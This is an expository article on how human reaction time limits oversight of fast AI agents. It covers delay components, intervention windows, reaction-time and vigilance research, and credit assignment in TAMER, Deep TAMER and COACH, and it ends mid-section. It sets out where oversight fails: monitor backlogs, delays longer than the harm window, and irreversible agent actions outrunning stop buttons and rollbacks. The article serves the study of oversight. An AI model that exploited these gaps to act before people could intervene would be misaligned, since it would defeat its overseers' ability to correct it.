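# Human reaction time as a limit on overseeing fast AI agents

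## What delay does to oversight

Human oversight of a machine means watching what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong. A person needs time to notice that something has happened, judge it and respond, and a machine that acts by itself does not usually wait. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 AI Impacts wiki entry on existential risk, opens by comparing this problem to a car's stopping distance. A car travels some way before the driver's foot reaches the pedal and farther while braking, so even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to use them. AI systems now answer email, run software and steer robots, often faster than anyone can follow. How much control people keep over them depends partly on how long each part of the human response takes.

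### Agents and the ways of overseeing them

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Warehouse robots and language models that run commands on somebody's computer can both be agents. A step is one action together with the situation in which the agent took it. Steps vary in size. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on how agents learn, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto count anything from setting the voltage on a robot's motor to deciding to go to graduate school as an action. They do not tie steps to fixed intervals of real time.

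A person can oversee an agent at work in several ways. The mildest is evaluative feedback, a signal that recent behaviour was good or bad, such as a key press or a spoken "no". In a takeover, the person takes the controls and does the job by hand, at least for a while. Stopping halts the agent without anyone taking over. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, but neither clause contains a time limit.

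Under approval, the agent proposes an action and waits until somebody allows it, so a slow answer mostly delays the work. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a checkpoint of this kind before any action that is irreversible, ambiguous or out of the ordinary. With feedback, takeover and stopping, the agent keeps acting during the delay, and a slow response may have consequences other than lost time. Even so, experienced users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, tend to stop approving each action and to interrupt more often when something looks odd, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*.

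Feedback matters most when the agent learns from it, and the terms for describing this come from reinforcement learning. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which can be a simple table or a large neural network. A reward is a number that the agent receives after a step. A robot that sorts parts might get +1 for each part it puts in the right place and a small penalty for jerky movement. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward over the long run. This is hard because a reward can come long after the actions that led to it. A chess program that gets +1 for a win, and nothing before that, has to work out which of its forty moves helped it win. Deciding which past steps a signal refers to, and how strongly, is called credit assignment.

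Knox and Stone (2009) argued in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that human feedback carries different information from a reward. A trainer can foresee that a move will turn out badly and criticise it at once, so the feedback judges recent behaviour, whereas a reward may reflect something the agent did long ago. Their learning method, TAMER, predicts the trainer's feedback on each possible action and picks the action with the highest prediction, without summing future rewards. The remaining difficulty in matching feedback to the right action is the short lag between the behaviour and the key press, which is enough to cause trouble with a fast agent.

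### The parts of the delay

The oversight delay, D, is the time from an agent's action to when a person's response takes effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a control loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor the result. Dividing this loop into smaller steps helps in analyzing its timing.

D = waiting + noticing + deciding + moving + transmission + taking effect

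Suppose that a manager looks in every ten minutes on an agent that pays invoices, and that the agent orders a wrong payment. With hypothetical figures, the delay might look like this:

| Part | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Nobody is looking yet | 300 s |
| Noticing | The manager opens the log and spots the payment | 30 s |
| Deciding | She compares the invoice and resolves to stop the agent | 60 s |
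| Moving | She finds the stop button and clicks it | 3 s |
| Transmission | The command travels to the server | 1 s |
| Taking effect | The agent's running processes shut down | 6 s |

The total delay is 400 seconds. Reaction time, which runs from a visible signal to the start of a person's response, covers only the 90 seconds of noticing and deciding. The detection delay, the time before anyone notices that something is wrong, is 330 seconds. The manager would save 45 seconds by reacting twice as fast and 150 seconds by looking twice as often.

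The 300 seconds of waiting are an average. When someone checks every T seconds, and faults are equally likely at any moment between checks, a fault that occurs u seconds after one check waits T − u seconds for the next. The average over all values of u from 0 to T is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (T − u) du = T/2

so periodic checking adds half the interval to the delay. Machines that look at the world in batches pay the same price. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Catch Me If You Can*, apply this reasoning to robots that plan several movements at once and carry them out before taking in a new camera image. GR00T, a robot-control model that plans 16 actions at a time, needs on average the duration of eight actions to respond to a change, plus 80 milliseconds of computing.

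T/2 is also a rather low estimate of the average wait. The longest wait is T. Irregular checking raises the average because more faults fall into the long gaps. Someone who alternates between gaps of one minute and nineteen minutes still checks every ten minutes on average, but the mean wait is about nine minutes instead of five. Reviewers also miss faults. If each check has an even chance of missing a fault that remains visible, the average wait grows from half an interval to one and a half intervals.

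Waiting gets longer still when cases queue for a reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a hypothetical incident in which automatic monitors raise 5,000 flags and the staff can process about 50 records of agent activity a week. If each flag needs its own record, the backlog takes 100 weeks to clear. Almost all of that delay comes from waiting for a person after the monitors have raised the flags. AI Impacts lists a counterargument to worries about speed, which is that AI will probably speed up the detection of problems as well as the problems themselves. That may well be true, but faster detection would do little to shorten the delay in this incident.

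Better displays shorten the time people take to notice something, and some of the time they take to decide, but only up to a point. *Relic* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating AI agents, distinguishes two difficulties: people struggle to understand the system's state when they see it in the machine's own terms, and they deliberate more slowly than the agents work, however clear the presentation. In some of the paper's trial sessions, useful work moved ahead while the human was still thinking.

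### Steps that pass and windows that close

The damage that a given delay does depends on the agent. If the agent takes r steps per second, the number of steps n that pass before the response takes effect is

n = r × D

Knox and Stone had people train an agent on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills until it has the momentum to climb out. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, or 6.7 times a second. Knox and Stone assumed that trainers responded 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after the action they were judging. In that time the agent took one to four more steps, so a key press could refer to any of several recent steps. Their other task was the puzzle game Tetris, where the agent acted less than once a second and trainers could easily judge single moves.

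The number of steps an agent takes before a human sees a mistake, n, depends on its step rate multiplied by the delay, so a slow agent checked rarely can take more unchecked steps than a fast one watched closely. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a secretary agent that sorts and answers a researcher's mail, handling dozens of items an hour. If it handles 36 an hour and the researcher reads the log every eight hours, she sees a mistake after four hours on average, by which time the agent has handled another 144 items. When several agents work in parallel, their step rates add up. A designer can also fix n directly by making the agent pause after a set number of steps, however long they take. Many systems have short limits in practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at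 most ten steps before a human intervened.

A count of steps does not tell whether anything bad has happened yet. For that one needs the intervention window, W, the time after an action begins during which a response can still prevent its harm. An intervention prevents the harm only if

D < W

Safety engineers have long used this inequality under other names. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that in cars, the standard ISO 26262 requires the time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state to be less than the time from the fault to the hazard it would cause. That response is automatic. The closest model for human responses is NUREG-1852, guidance on fires in nuclear power plants that the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, published in 2007. Plant staff must show, with a crew demonstrating it in practice, that operators can diagnose the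 need for an action, travel to the right place, carry it out and confirm that it worked, all before the undesired consequence occurs.

The NRC also wants spare time, since a drill leaves out problems such as locked doors, stiff handwheels and smoke. One exercise suggested a margin equal to the demonstrated time, though the NRC did not make that a general rule. If the crew cannot complete the action in time, the plant must change the procedure or rely on something other than manual action, such as automatic fire suppression.

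Spare time is necessary because both D and W vary. In the invoice example, if the bank releases a payment 480 seconds after the agent orders it, the manager's average delay of 400 seconds fits inside the window. But the steps after the wait take 100 seconds, so she succeeds only when the wait is shorter than 380 seconds. With checks every 600 seconds, that happens 63% of the time. An average delay below the window therefore gives little assurance, and a claim that a person "can intervene" needs to include how often the intervention would arrive in time.

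The delay can exceed the window for intervening because the window shrinks or because the delay grows. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that more autonomy can shorten the window while giving each person more activity to supervise, which tends to lengthen the delay. It also reports that when people supervise machines remotely or several at a time, the time available is among the strongest predictors of a successful takeover, often ahead of experience. Even when the delay is shorter than the window, the person still has to choose the right response.

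### The wrong step, or the right step too late

Misattribution occurs when a learner applies a person's praise or blame to a step the person did not mean. For example, the trainer in Mountain Car might press the key for "bad" because the car has just pushed the wrong way, but the car has corrected itself by the time the signal arrives. If the learner applies feedback to its most recent step, it will penalize the correction, and the trainer's accurate feedback will make its policy worse.

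Good records often make it possible to correct feedback that delay has attached to the wrong step. If the system stores every step and key press with its time, a program can use the likely delay to work out which steps the person may have been reacting to, and divide the blame among them. If the assumed delay later proves wrong, anyone can run the matching again on the same data. But when a person's delay varies by more than the length of a step, the times alone are not enough to identify the step the person meant. Correcting the match also cannot undo what the agent has already done because of a wrong lesson.

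An overseer can know exactly which step was wrong and still stop the agent too late, for example after it has sent an email. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists messages to third parties, financial transactions, changes to live databases and the release of code to live systems as examples of irreversible actions, for which review after the fact may not be enough. A company can often restore a database from a copy, but this does not undo effects outside the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* treats the consequences that remain after a restoration as something to measure separately, and it lists detection delay and attribution error as separate quantities. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that emergency switches and rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier state, might not be effective against agents that take consequential and irreversible actions.

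Many delays fall between harmless and fatal, where a late correction still works but takes more effort. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that picks a software component without asking, then writes the parts and tests that rely on it. A developer who objects an hour later can still reverse the choice, but whatever the agent has built on it has to be redone. Here n matters more than W, because each dependent step adds to the rework. A developer who intervenes sooner, however, may not yet know enough to judge the choice well.

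A response that comes too late to stop one harm can still prevent the next. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which halts or overrides a single output, from slower work on records gathered over days or weeks, which leads to retraining or redesign. An hour's delay hardly matters for the slower work, unless a mistake causes its most serious harm the first time it occurs.

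## How long people take to notice and respond

The fastest response an overseer could give is to press a button when a light comes on. Psychologists call this a simple reaction. The person knows which signal is coming, has a finger on the button and has nothing to decide. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) timed 1,469 New Zealanders aged 18 to 65 as they pressed a mouse button whenever a large bull's eye appeared on a screen. The average was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting screen and mouse delays. From these times and each person's finger-tapping speed, they estimated that detecting the bull's eye took about 131 milliseconds. Reaction time increased by about half a millisecond per year of age, mainly because older people moved more slowly.

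Woods and colleagues had chosen fast equipment. Other large studies reported averages from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds, and ordinary computers may explain part of the spread, since hardware and software can add as much as 100 milliseconds. *The Tölz Temporal Topography Study* tested reactions to lights across the field of vision. People in their thirties averaged 345 milliseconds, and each degree away from the centre of gaze added 1.66 milliseconds. A quarter to a third of a second is therefore about the best to expect from someone who is ready for an obvious signal.

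### Choosing and searching

Most oversight involves a choice, even if only between stopping the agent and leaving it alone. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, people had to judge whether an object matched a target in both colour and shape. The youngest group took 476 milliseconds on average and the oldest took 595, more than twice as long as the simple reactions.

The time also grows with the number of possible responses. In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick found that it grows with the logarithm of that number. In its usual modern form, Hick's law gives the average time T to choose among N equally likely options as

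T = T₀ + b log₂ N

where T₀ covers seeing the signal and moving, and b is the extra time for each doubling of the options. Hick's own version used log(N + 1) and had no T₀, as *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* explains.

The value of b depends on how naturally the responses fit the signals. *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* reports a pilot experiment with six young adults in which a lamp showed which button to press. Each doubling of the number of buttons added 31 milliseconds to the reaction time. When the task was to press the button opposite the lit one, each doubling added 68 milliseconds. Going from one button to eight, which is three doublings, would add about 90 milliseconds in the first task and 200 in the second.

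Part of Hick's effect comes from how often people use each response. With two buttons, each comes up more often and more recently than with eight. In *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*, van 't Wout (2017) held frequency and recency constant for some of the signals, and the effect of the number of options shrank by about two-thirds for those signals. An overseer may therefore be slow to press the stop button, because it is probably the button they have used least, and removing other buttons would not make it more familiar.

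Often no alarm signals that an agent has gone wrong, and the overseer has to find the fault among many things that look normal. Psychologists study this with visual search, in which people look for a target among other shapes. For *What Are the Shapes of Response Time Distributions in Visual Search?*, Palmer, Horowitz and colleagues collected about 4,000 trials from each of 28 people, with 3 to 18 shapes on the screen. They used three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. When people look for a red bar among green ones, adding more green bars typically makes almost no difference to how long they take. Finding a red vertical bar among green vertical and red horizontal ones typically takes about 10 milliseconds longer for each added shape. Finding a 2 among 5s, drawn as on a digital clock, typically takes 30 to 60 milliseconds longer for each added character, so going from 3 characters to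 18 adds roughly half a second to a second.

Confirming that nothing is wrong tends to take longer than finding a fault. If people checked s items one by one, taking b for each, they would find a target halfway through on average but would have to check everything before answering "no":

time to find a target = a₂ + b × s/2

time to report none = a₁ + b × s

Here a₁ and a₂ cover everything other than searching. *Estimating stimulus-processing time via position slopes in visual search* describes this model but rejects its assumptions as certainly wrong, so b is not a true inspection time per item. Still, people are slow to answer "no". *On the link between attentional search and the oculomotor system* reports that, with only three or six shapes on the screen, the median time to report that a target was absent was 705 milliseconds when colour alone distinguished the target and 1,215 milliseconds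 when people had to check a combination of features. An overseer of a reliable agent answers "no" nearly every time. Real checks take much longer than these because an agent's log is mostly text, which the overseer has to read.

### The slow tail

Averages describe these times rather badly. *Moving Beyond the Mean in Studies of Mental Chronometry* points out that response times are almost always skewed, with most near the fast end and a few very slow. One reason is that nerves and muscles set a minimum time, but there is no maximum. Another is that influences on speed may multiply. If tiredness, distraction and an awkward display each lengthen a response by some percentage, their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Many independent influences of this kind produce a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve.

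As an illustration, suppose an overseer's response times are log-normal, with a median of 0.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4 on the natural log scale. About 20% of responses come within 0.5 seconds, 81% within 1 second and over 99% within 2 seconds. The mean is 0.76 seconds. An agent that acts every 150 milliseconds, like the one in Mountain Car, takes five steps during a response of average length, but about twelve or more during the slowest 1% of responses. About 1 response in 230 takes longer than 2 seconds. Under a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, only about 1 in 24,000 would, so a designer who assumed one would underestimate the frequency of these slow responses by a factor of about 100.

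An average also doesn't show how a task slows people down. William Hockley's *Analysis of response time distributions in the study of cognitive processes* (1984) compared searching a display with searching one's memory. Hockley described the response times with an ex-Gaussian distribution, which adds a time drawn from a bell curve with mean μ to a time drawn from an exponential distribution with mean τ. The overall mean is μ + τ. As the number of items grew, much of the slowing in visual search came from an increase in μ, which moved the whole distribution later. In memory search, τ grew much more than μ, so the fastest responses stayed about as fast while the slowest got slower. Knox and Stone reprinted some of Hockley's histograms to support their assumption that no trainer responds within 0.2 seconds.

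If checking an agent's action against remembered rules resembles memory search, adding rules would lengthen an overseer's slowest responses but not the quickest ones. A demonstration with only a few quick responses would not show the slowdown.

In one case the average hid an effect. In *Analysis of response time distributions*, Heathcote, Popiel and Mewhort studied the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. People are slow when the word "red" appears in green ink. When the ink matched the word, the mean times showed no benefit. Matching ink sped up the bell-curve part of the distribution but lengthened the exponential tail, and the two changes cancelled out in the mean.

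Researchers often discard very slow responses as outliers. Palmer and colleagues warn that excluding times beyond a set number of standard deviations from the mean removes far more of the slow tail than of the fast one. Losing those slow responses may be harmless in a study of attention, but it is a serious problem for oversight because they are the most likely to miss the intervention window.

### The price of hurrying

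People can respond faster by deciding on less evidence. Ratcliff's *A Theory of Memory Retrieval* gives the standard account, which models a decision as a random walk. Evidence arrives bit by bit, some of it misleading, and pushes a running total up or down until it reaches one of two thresholds. For an overseer, the upper threshold might mean "stop the agent" and the lower one "let it continue". Thresholds that are close together give quick decisions, but a short run of misleading evidence can then lead to the wrong one. The model also helps explain the slow tail of response times, since the total sometimes wanders for a long time before it reaches either threshold.

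In the simplest version the total starts at zero, the thresholds lie at +a and −a, the total drifts towards the correct one at an average rate v, and the noise has a variance of 1 per second. Then

chance of error = 1 / (1 + e^(2av))

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Take v = 1.5 and suppose that an overseer judges 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. These figures are again hypothetical, and the times leave out seeing the signal and moving.

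| | Careful (a = 1) | Hurried (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average decision time | 0.60 s | 0.21 s |
| Wrong decisions | 4.7% | 18% |
| Harmless actions stopped, of 990 | 47 | 181 |
| Harmful actions missed, of 10 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The overseer saves 0.4 seconds per decision by hurrying, but makes nearly four times as many mistakes of both kinds. Starting the total nearer to "stop" would reduce the misses but stop even more harmless actions. Clearer evidence works better than either change. If a better display doubled v to 3, the hurried overseer would make errors in only 4.7% of decisions and would decide in 0.15 seconds.

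Even in the simple task that Woods and colleagues used, people who often pressed the button at the wrong time had somewhat shorter reaction times but missed more of the signals. Woods and colleagues think some of these people's quick responses were lucky guesses, begun before they saw the signal.

### Stopping an action already under way

Psychologists use a separate experiment, the stop-signal task, to study stopping. People press a left or right key to match an arrow, as quickly as they can. On about a quarter of the trials, a stop signal, such as a cross that replaces the arrow, appears shortly after the arrow, and they have to try not to press. When they succeed, there is no key press to time, so researchers have to infer how long stopping takes.

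Logan and Cowan's *On the ability to inhibit thought and action* (1984) treats each trial as a race. The arrow starts a "go" process and the stop signal starts a "stop" process, which run independently, and whichever finishes first determines whether the key goes down. If the signal comes d milliseconds after the arrow, then

chance of failing to stop = chance that go time < d + stopping time

To estimate the stopping time, the experimenter varies the signal delay, d, usually making the signal 50 milliseconds later after each successful stop and 50 milliseconds earlier after each failure. The delay settles where the person fails about half the time. The stop process must then finish at about the median go time, because the faster half of the key presses happen before it finishes. *Towards Conceptual Clarification of Proactive Inhibitory Control* gives an example in which the median go time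 is 300 milliseconds and the average signal delay is 100, so the stopping time is the difference, 200 milliseconds. If the person fails on 45% of stop trials, the experimenter uses the 45th percentile of the go times instead of the median.

Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019), in *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, recommend keeping stop signals to a minority of trials, because people who expect one delay their key presses to wait for it, which makes the estimates less reliable. Bissett (2014), in *Evaluating the Independent Race Model for the Stop Signal Paradigm*, reported that the race model's assumption that responding and stopping are independent fails when the signal follows the arrow very closely.

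A stopping time of 200 milliseconds would be a poor estimate for an overseer with a stop button. People in the experiment hold back their own finger after a signal they already understand. An overseer has to judge that the agent's action is bad and then make a movement, which is closer to a choice reaction followed by a press. The laboratory figure applies most directly when the agent needs approval to act and an overseer who is already reaching for "allow" notices a problem.

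The idea of a race applies to overseeing agents better than the number does. The overseer's response has to take effect before the agent's action causes harm. If the overseer's response times follow the log-normal distribution above and there are no other delays, the chance of intervening in time is 50% with a window of 0.7 seconds and 81% with a window of 1 second.

Verbruggen and colleagues also discuss trials in which the stop process apparently never starts. Some people press the key even when the stop signal appears together with the arrow and they have plenty of time to hold back. If the overseer failed to respond at all to one fault in ten, the chance of success with a one-second window would fall from 81% to 73%, and lengthening the window could not raise it above 90%.

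### Rare faults and long watches

Signals in laboratory tests come often, whereas an overseer may watch for hours before anything goes wrong. In a test by Woods and colleagues, a bull's eye appeared every 1 to 1.8 seconds. People responded almost 30 milliseconds faster after the longest gaps than after the shortest, probably because they were readier by then. They missed about 3% of the signals, even though the whole test took only about four minutes.

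Radar operators were missing submarines during the Second World War, and Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the British air force. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes experiments in which people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps, and pressed a key when it made a rare double step. They missed roughly one double step in six in the first half hour and about one in four after that. Most of the decline therefore came early, and shortening a shift from two hours to one would have prevented little of it.

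People often miss things that rarely appear, even when they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people also answered "no" more quickly, having learned that there was usually nothing to find. The overseer of an agent that rarely makes mistakes is in the same position, so making the agent more reliable may make each remaining mistake harder to catch.

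A miss costs far more time than a slow reaction, because the fault then waits for another check. If each regular check has an independent chance q of missing a fault that stays visible, the average wait is

1/2 + q / (1 − q)

intervals. With 7% misses that comes to 0.58 intervals, and with 30% to 0.93. For the manager who looks at the invoice agent every ten minutes, the difference is about three and a half minutes.

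### What practice and warnings can shorten

Practice shortens the choice of a response more than any other part of reaction time. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which well-trained people chose equally fast however many options they had, so Hick's law no longer applied. But a few tries are not enough. The six people in the lamp-and-button pilot showed no improvement over fewer than 30 trials. Many overseers will never press a real emergency stop that many times, but drills could give them the practice.

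Practice improves searching less clearly. In *Measuring the Performance of Attention Networks with the Dalhousie Computerized Attention Battery*, people looking for a target with one distinctive feature averaged 646 milliseconds on the first day and 610 a day later. The extra time per added item did not change, but it was already almost zero in this easy task, so the result is weak evidence that practice can't reduce it.

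A good warning can save more time than practice because the overseer no longer has to search. If a program highlights the suspicious item, finding it is more like spotting a red bar among green ones, and an alarm that sounds at once also removes the wait until the next check. The overseer still has to judge whether the highlighted action is harmful. If nearly all the warnings are false, real faults will still be rare among the items the overseer checks, and the overseer is likely to miss some of them again.

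Neither practice nor warnings can reduce reaction time to zero. Woods and colleagues counted any press within 110 milliseconds of the signal as a false alarm because it came too early to be a response. Even the youngest group in their study, aged 18 to 24, averaged 200 milliseconds after correction for equipment.

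## Matching delayed feedback to the action it was meant for

Since 2009, researchers have built several learning methods for estimating which of a fast agent's recent steps a trainer meant to praise or blame. Most rely on the timing of the signal and an assumption about how long people take to respond.

### How TAMER divides the credit

TAMER, the earliest of these methods, picks the action for which it predicts the best feedback. Let H(s, a) be the feedback that the trainer would give to action a in situation s, and let Ĥ(s, a) be the program's current estimate. When the trainer presses a key, the program receives a number h, such as +1 or −1, and uses the difference between h and Ĥ(s, a) to correct its estimate. If the trainer doesn't press a key, the program leaves its estimate unchanged, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

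If each step lasts several seconds, h simply belongs to the latest one. For faster agents, Knox and Stone start from a delay distribution, a curve f(x) over the time x between a step and the trainer's signal about it. The area under the curve between two times is the assumed probability that the delay lies between them. Knox and Stone also assume that each signal refers to exactly one step. A step's credit is the probability that the trainer meant that step. If step i began tᵢ seconds before the signal and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, then

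cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

and the credits of all recent steps add up to 1.

In Mountain Car, with its 150-millisecond steps, Knox and Stone treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely and all others as impossible. The curve is then flat over 0.4 seconds, and a step's credit is the part of it that falls inside this window, divided by 0.4. For a key press that comes just as a step ends, the credits are:

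| Step, counting back | Time before the key press | Part inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 s | none | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth | 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

A press halfway through a step spreads the credit a little further, over four steps that receive 6%, 37.5%, 37.5% and 19%. Either way, no step receives more than 37.5%.

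The program then compares h with the credit-weighted sum of its estimates for these steps:

error = h − Σ cᵢ Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

It corrects the estimates in proportion to the error, and those for steps with more credit change more.

Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents this way. Over the first five attempts, their agents did better on average than a standard reinforcement learner that Knox and Stone had tuned for good results over twenty attempts. After that the two were about equal, and agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the standard learner. The gain was larger in Tetris, where steps were slow and the program didn't have to match feedback to earlier actions. Nine trainers got their Tetris agents to clear about 66 lines per game by the third game, while a comparable learner without a trainer cleared about 30 after hundreds of games. The need for matching may explain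 part of the smaller gain in Mountain Car, but Mountain Car is also much easier for a program to learn alone. Knox and Stone did not compare TAMER with a version that ignored the delay, so their results don't show how much the delay distribution helped.

### How a late key press teaches the wrong lesson

Suppose the car has been wrongly pushing left and then switches to pushing right. The trainer presses "bad" because of the last push to the left. For simplicity, suppose the program stores one number for each direction, starts both at 0, and corrects them by a fifth of the error times the credit.

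If the press comes 0.45 seconds after that last left push began, the push is the third step back. The two latest steps, both pushes to the right, share a credit of 0.25, and the left pushes receive 0.75. With h = −1, the estimate for "left" falls to −0.15 and the estimate for "right" to −0.05. The agent now prefers pushing right, as the trainer wanted, although a quarter of the penalty went to that correct action.

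If the press comes 0.9 seconds after the last left push began, that push is the sixth step back and gets no credit. All the credit goes to the second, third and fourth steps back, which were pushes to the right. The estimate for "right" falls to −0.20 while "left" stays at 0, so the agent goes back to pushing left.

A delay of 0.9 seconds isn't very unusual. In the log-normal distribution used earlier for an overseer making a choice, the median response time is 0.7 seconds, about a quarter of responses take longer than 0.9 seconds, and 65% take longer than 0.6 seconds. Someone whose only task is to watch one simulated car may well be quicker.

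The same late press would have done no harm if the car had kept pushing left. The program would still have blamed the wrong steps, but the car would have been making the same mistake in them. Misattribution matters only when the action in the credited steps differs from the intended one, which happens mostly when behaviour has just changed. If an agent repeats each action for m steps and the credit lands k steps late, with k smaller than m, then the credit from a press at a random moment falls on a different action with probability k/m. For actions that last 20 steps and credit that lands 3 steps late, that is 15%. The real share is probably higher, since trainers tend to react when something changes.

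The same action can also be correct at one step and wrong at another. In Mountain Car, whether pushing left is correct depends on the part of the swing, so if feedback on a bad left push arrives after the car has turned round, it may penalize a good one.

Some of these errors average out over many signals. A harmless action that follows good and bad steps equally often will receive about as much undeserved praise as blame. But if the agent regularly makes a mistake and then corrects it, late blame for the mistake falls on the correction every time, and more feedback of the same kind further discourages the agent from correcting itself.

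### Narrow and wide windows

One remedy is to allow for longer delays. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced TAMER's simple prediction model with a deep neural network that could learn from the images of a video game. For a step that lasted from time tₛ to time tₑ, and feedback h at time t_f, the network tries to make this loss small:

loss = w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

w = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from x = t_f − tₑ to x = t_f − tₛ

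The weight w is the same integral as TAMER's credit, but the network compares its estimate for each step with h separately, rather than comparing only the weighted sum of the estimates. Warnell and colleagues assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds were equally likely. Their program stored every step-feedback pair with a weight above zero and kept learning from the stored pairs between key presses.

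Trainers taught an agent to play the Atari game Bowling with 15 minutes of feedback, and the agent often played better than they did. Several reinforcement learning methods without a trainer had scored only 35 to 70 of a possible 270 points after days of training. A window almost ten times as wide as the one in Mountain Car therefore did not prevent the agent from learning this game.

In the example with the late key press, the wide window would have helped. The pushes to the right after the mistake fill only 0.55 seconds of the 3.8-second window, so they get about 14% of the blame. The other 86% goes to pushes to the left, if the car had been pushing left for more than three seconds. If it had pushed left for just one step, that step would get 4% of the blame, and the correct pushes before and after it would get the rest. A wide window therefore works better for long mistakes than for brief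 ones.

The table below shows the trade-off with illustrative figures. It again assumes log-normal delays with a median of 0.7 seconds, 150-millisecond steps and a key press at the end of a step.

| Assumed window | Most credit one step can get | Signals with a delay inside the window | Average credit that reaches the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 s | 37.5% | 35% | 13% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 s | 25% | 63% | 15% |
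| 0.2 to 1 s | 19% | 81% | 15% |
| 0.2 to 4 s | 4% | nearly all | 4% |

The narrow window misses most of the intended steps, and the widest one covers them all but gives each very little credit. The best windows lie in between, but they aren't much better than the narrow one. Even using the exact distribution of the trainer's delays as f would put only about 15% of the credit on the right step, because the delays vary by several steps. If the same agent took one step per second, that figure would be about 70%.

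### A fixed shift and a fading trace

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, presented COACH, which changes the agent's policy directly instead of predicting the trainer's feedback. They tested it on a small, camera-equipped wheeled robot that chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds, too fast for a person to give feedback on single steps.

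COACH handles the delay in two parts. First, it shifts all feedback back by a fixed number of steps. MacGlashan and colleagues used six, which is 0.198 seconds. Second, it keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of what the agent did recently, in which older steps gradually fade. At every step the program updates the trace e and the adjustable numbers θ that make up the policy:

e ← λe + g

θ ← θ + α f e

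Here g is the change that would make the action from six steps ago more likely, f is the feedback (zero if there is none) and α sets the size of the correction. Praise makes all the actions in the trace more likely and blame makes them less likely. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how fast the trace fades. An action k steps before the shifted one keeps a weight of λᵏ.

For ordinary praise and blame, λ was 0.95, which halves the weight about every 0.45 seconds. If a trainer responds 0.9 seconds after a mistake, the mistake lies about 21 steps beyond the shift and still has 34% of the full weight. TAMER's window in Mountain Car would have given it no weight. But each of the 21 steps after the mistake has more weight than the mistake, and together they receive about two-thirds of the blame. MacGlashan and colleagues put typical delays at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so their shift covers only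 the fastest responses and the trace has to cover the rest.

Using COACH, a trainer taught the robot five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, using a window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the robot learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget earlier lessons. The comparison is weak evidence about other people because one of the researchers did all the training. It also shows little about delay, because MacGlashan and colleagues attributed the forgetting to how TAMER interprets the size of a signal. After many quick presses for "good", TAMER treated a single later press as a lower rating and reduced its estimate of an action the trainer had just praised.

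MacGlashan and colleagues called COACH "convergent" because they argued that it reliably settles on a policy that small changes can't improve. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that the original method can settle on a policy that is not the best, and they proved convergence for a modified version under three kinds of feedback. In their version, consistent feedback on each action arrives before the agent takes the next one, so the proof doesn't cover the delayed feedback that MacGlashan and colleagues added the shift to handle.

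### One constant delay for fifty people

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had trainers give feedback by holding a mouse pointer over a scale from bad to good, instead of pressing keys. Trainers move the pointer as their opinion changes, so every step receives a rating. The researchers argue that this makes the delay steady enough to correct with one constant shift. They shifted all ratings 2 seconds earlier in a bowling game and 1 second earlier in two maze games, Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek, after trying the games themselves to choose these values.

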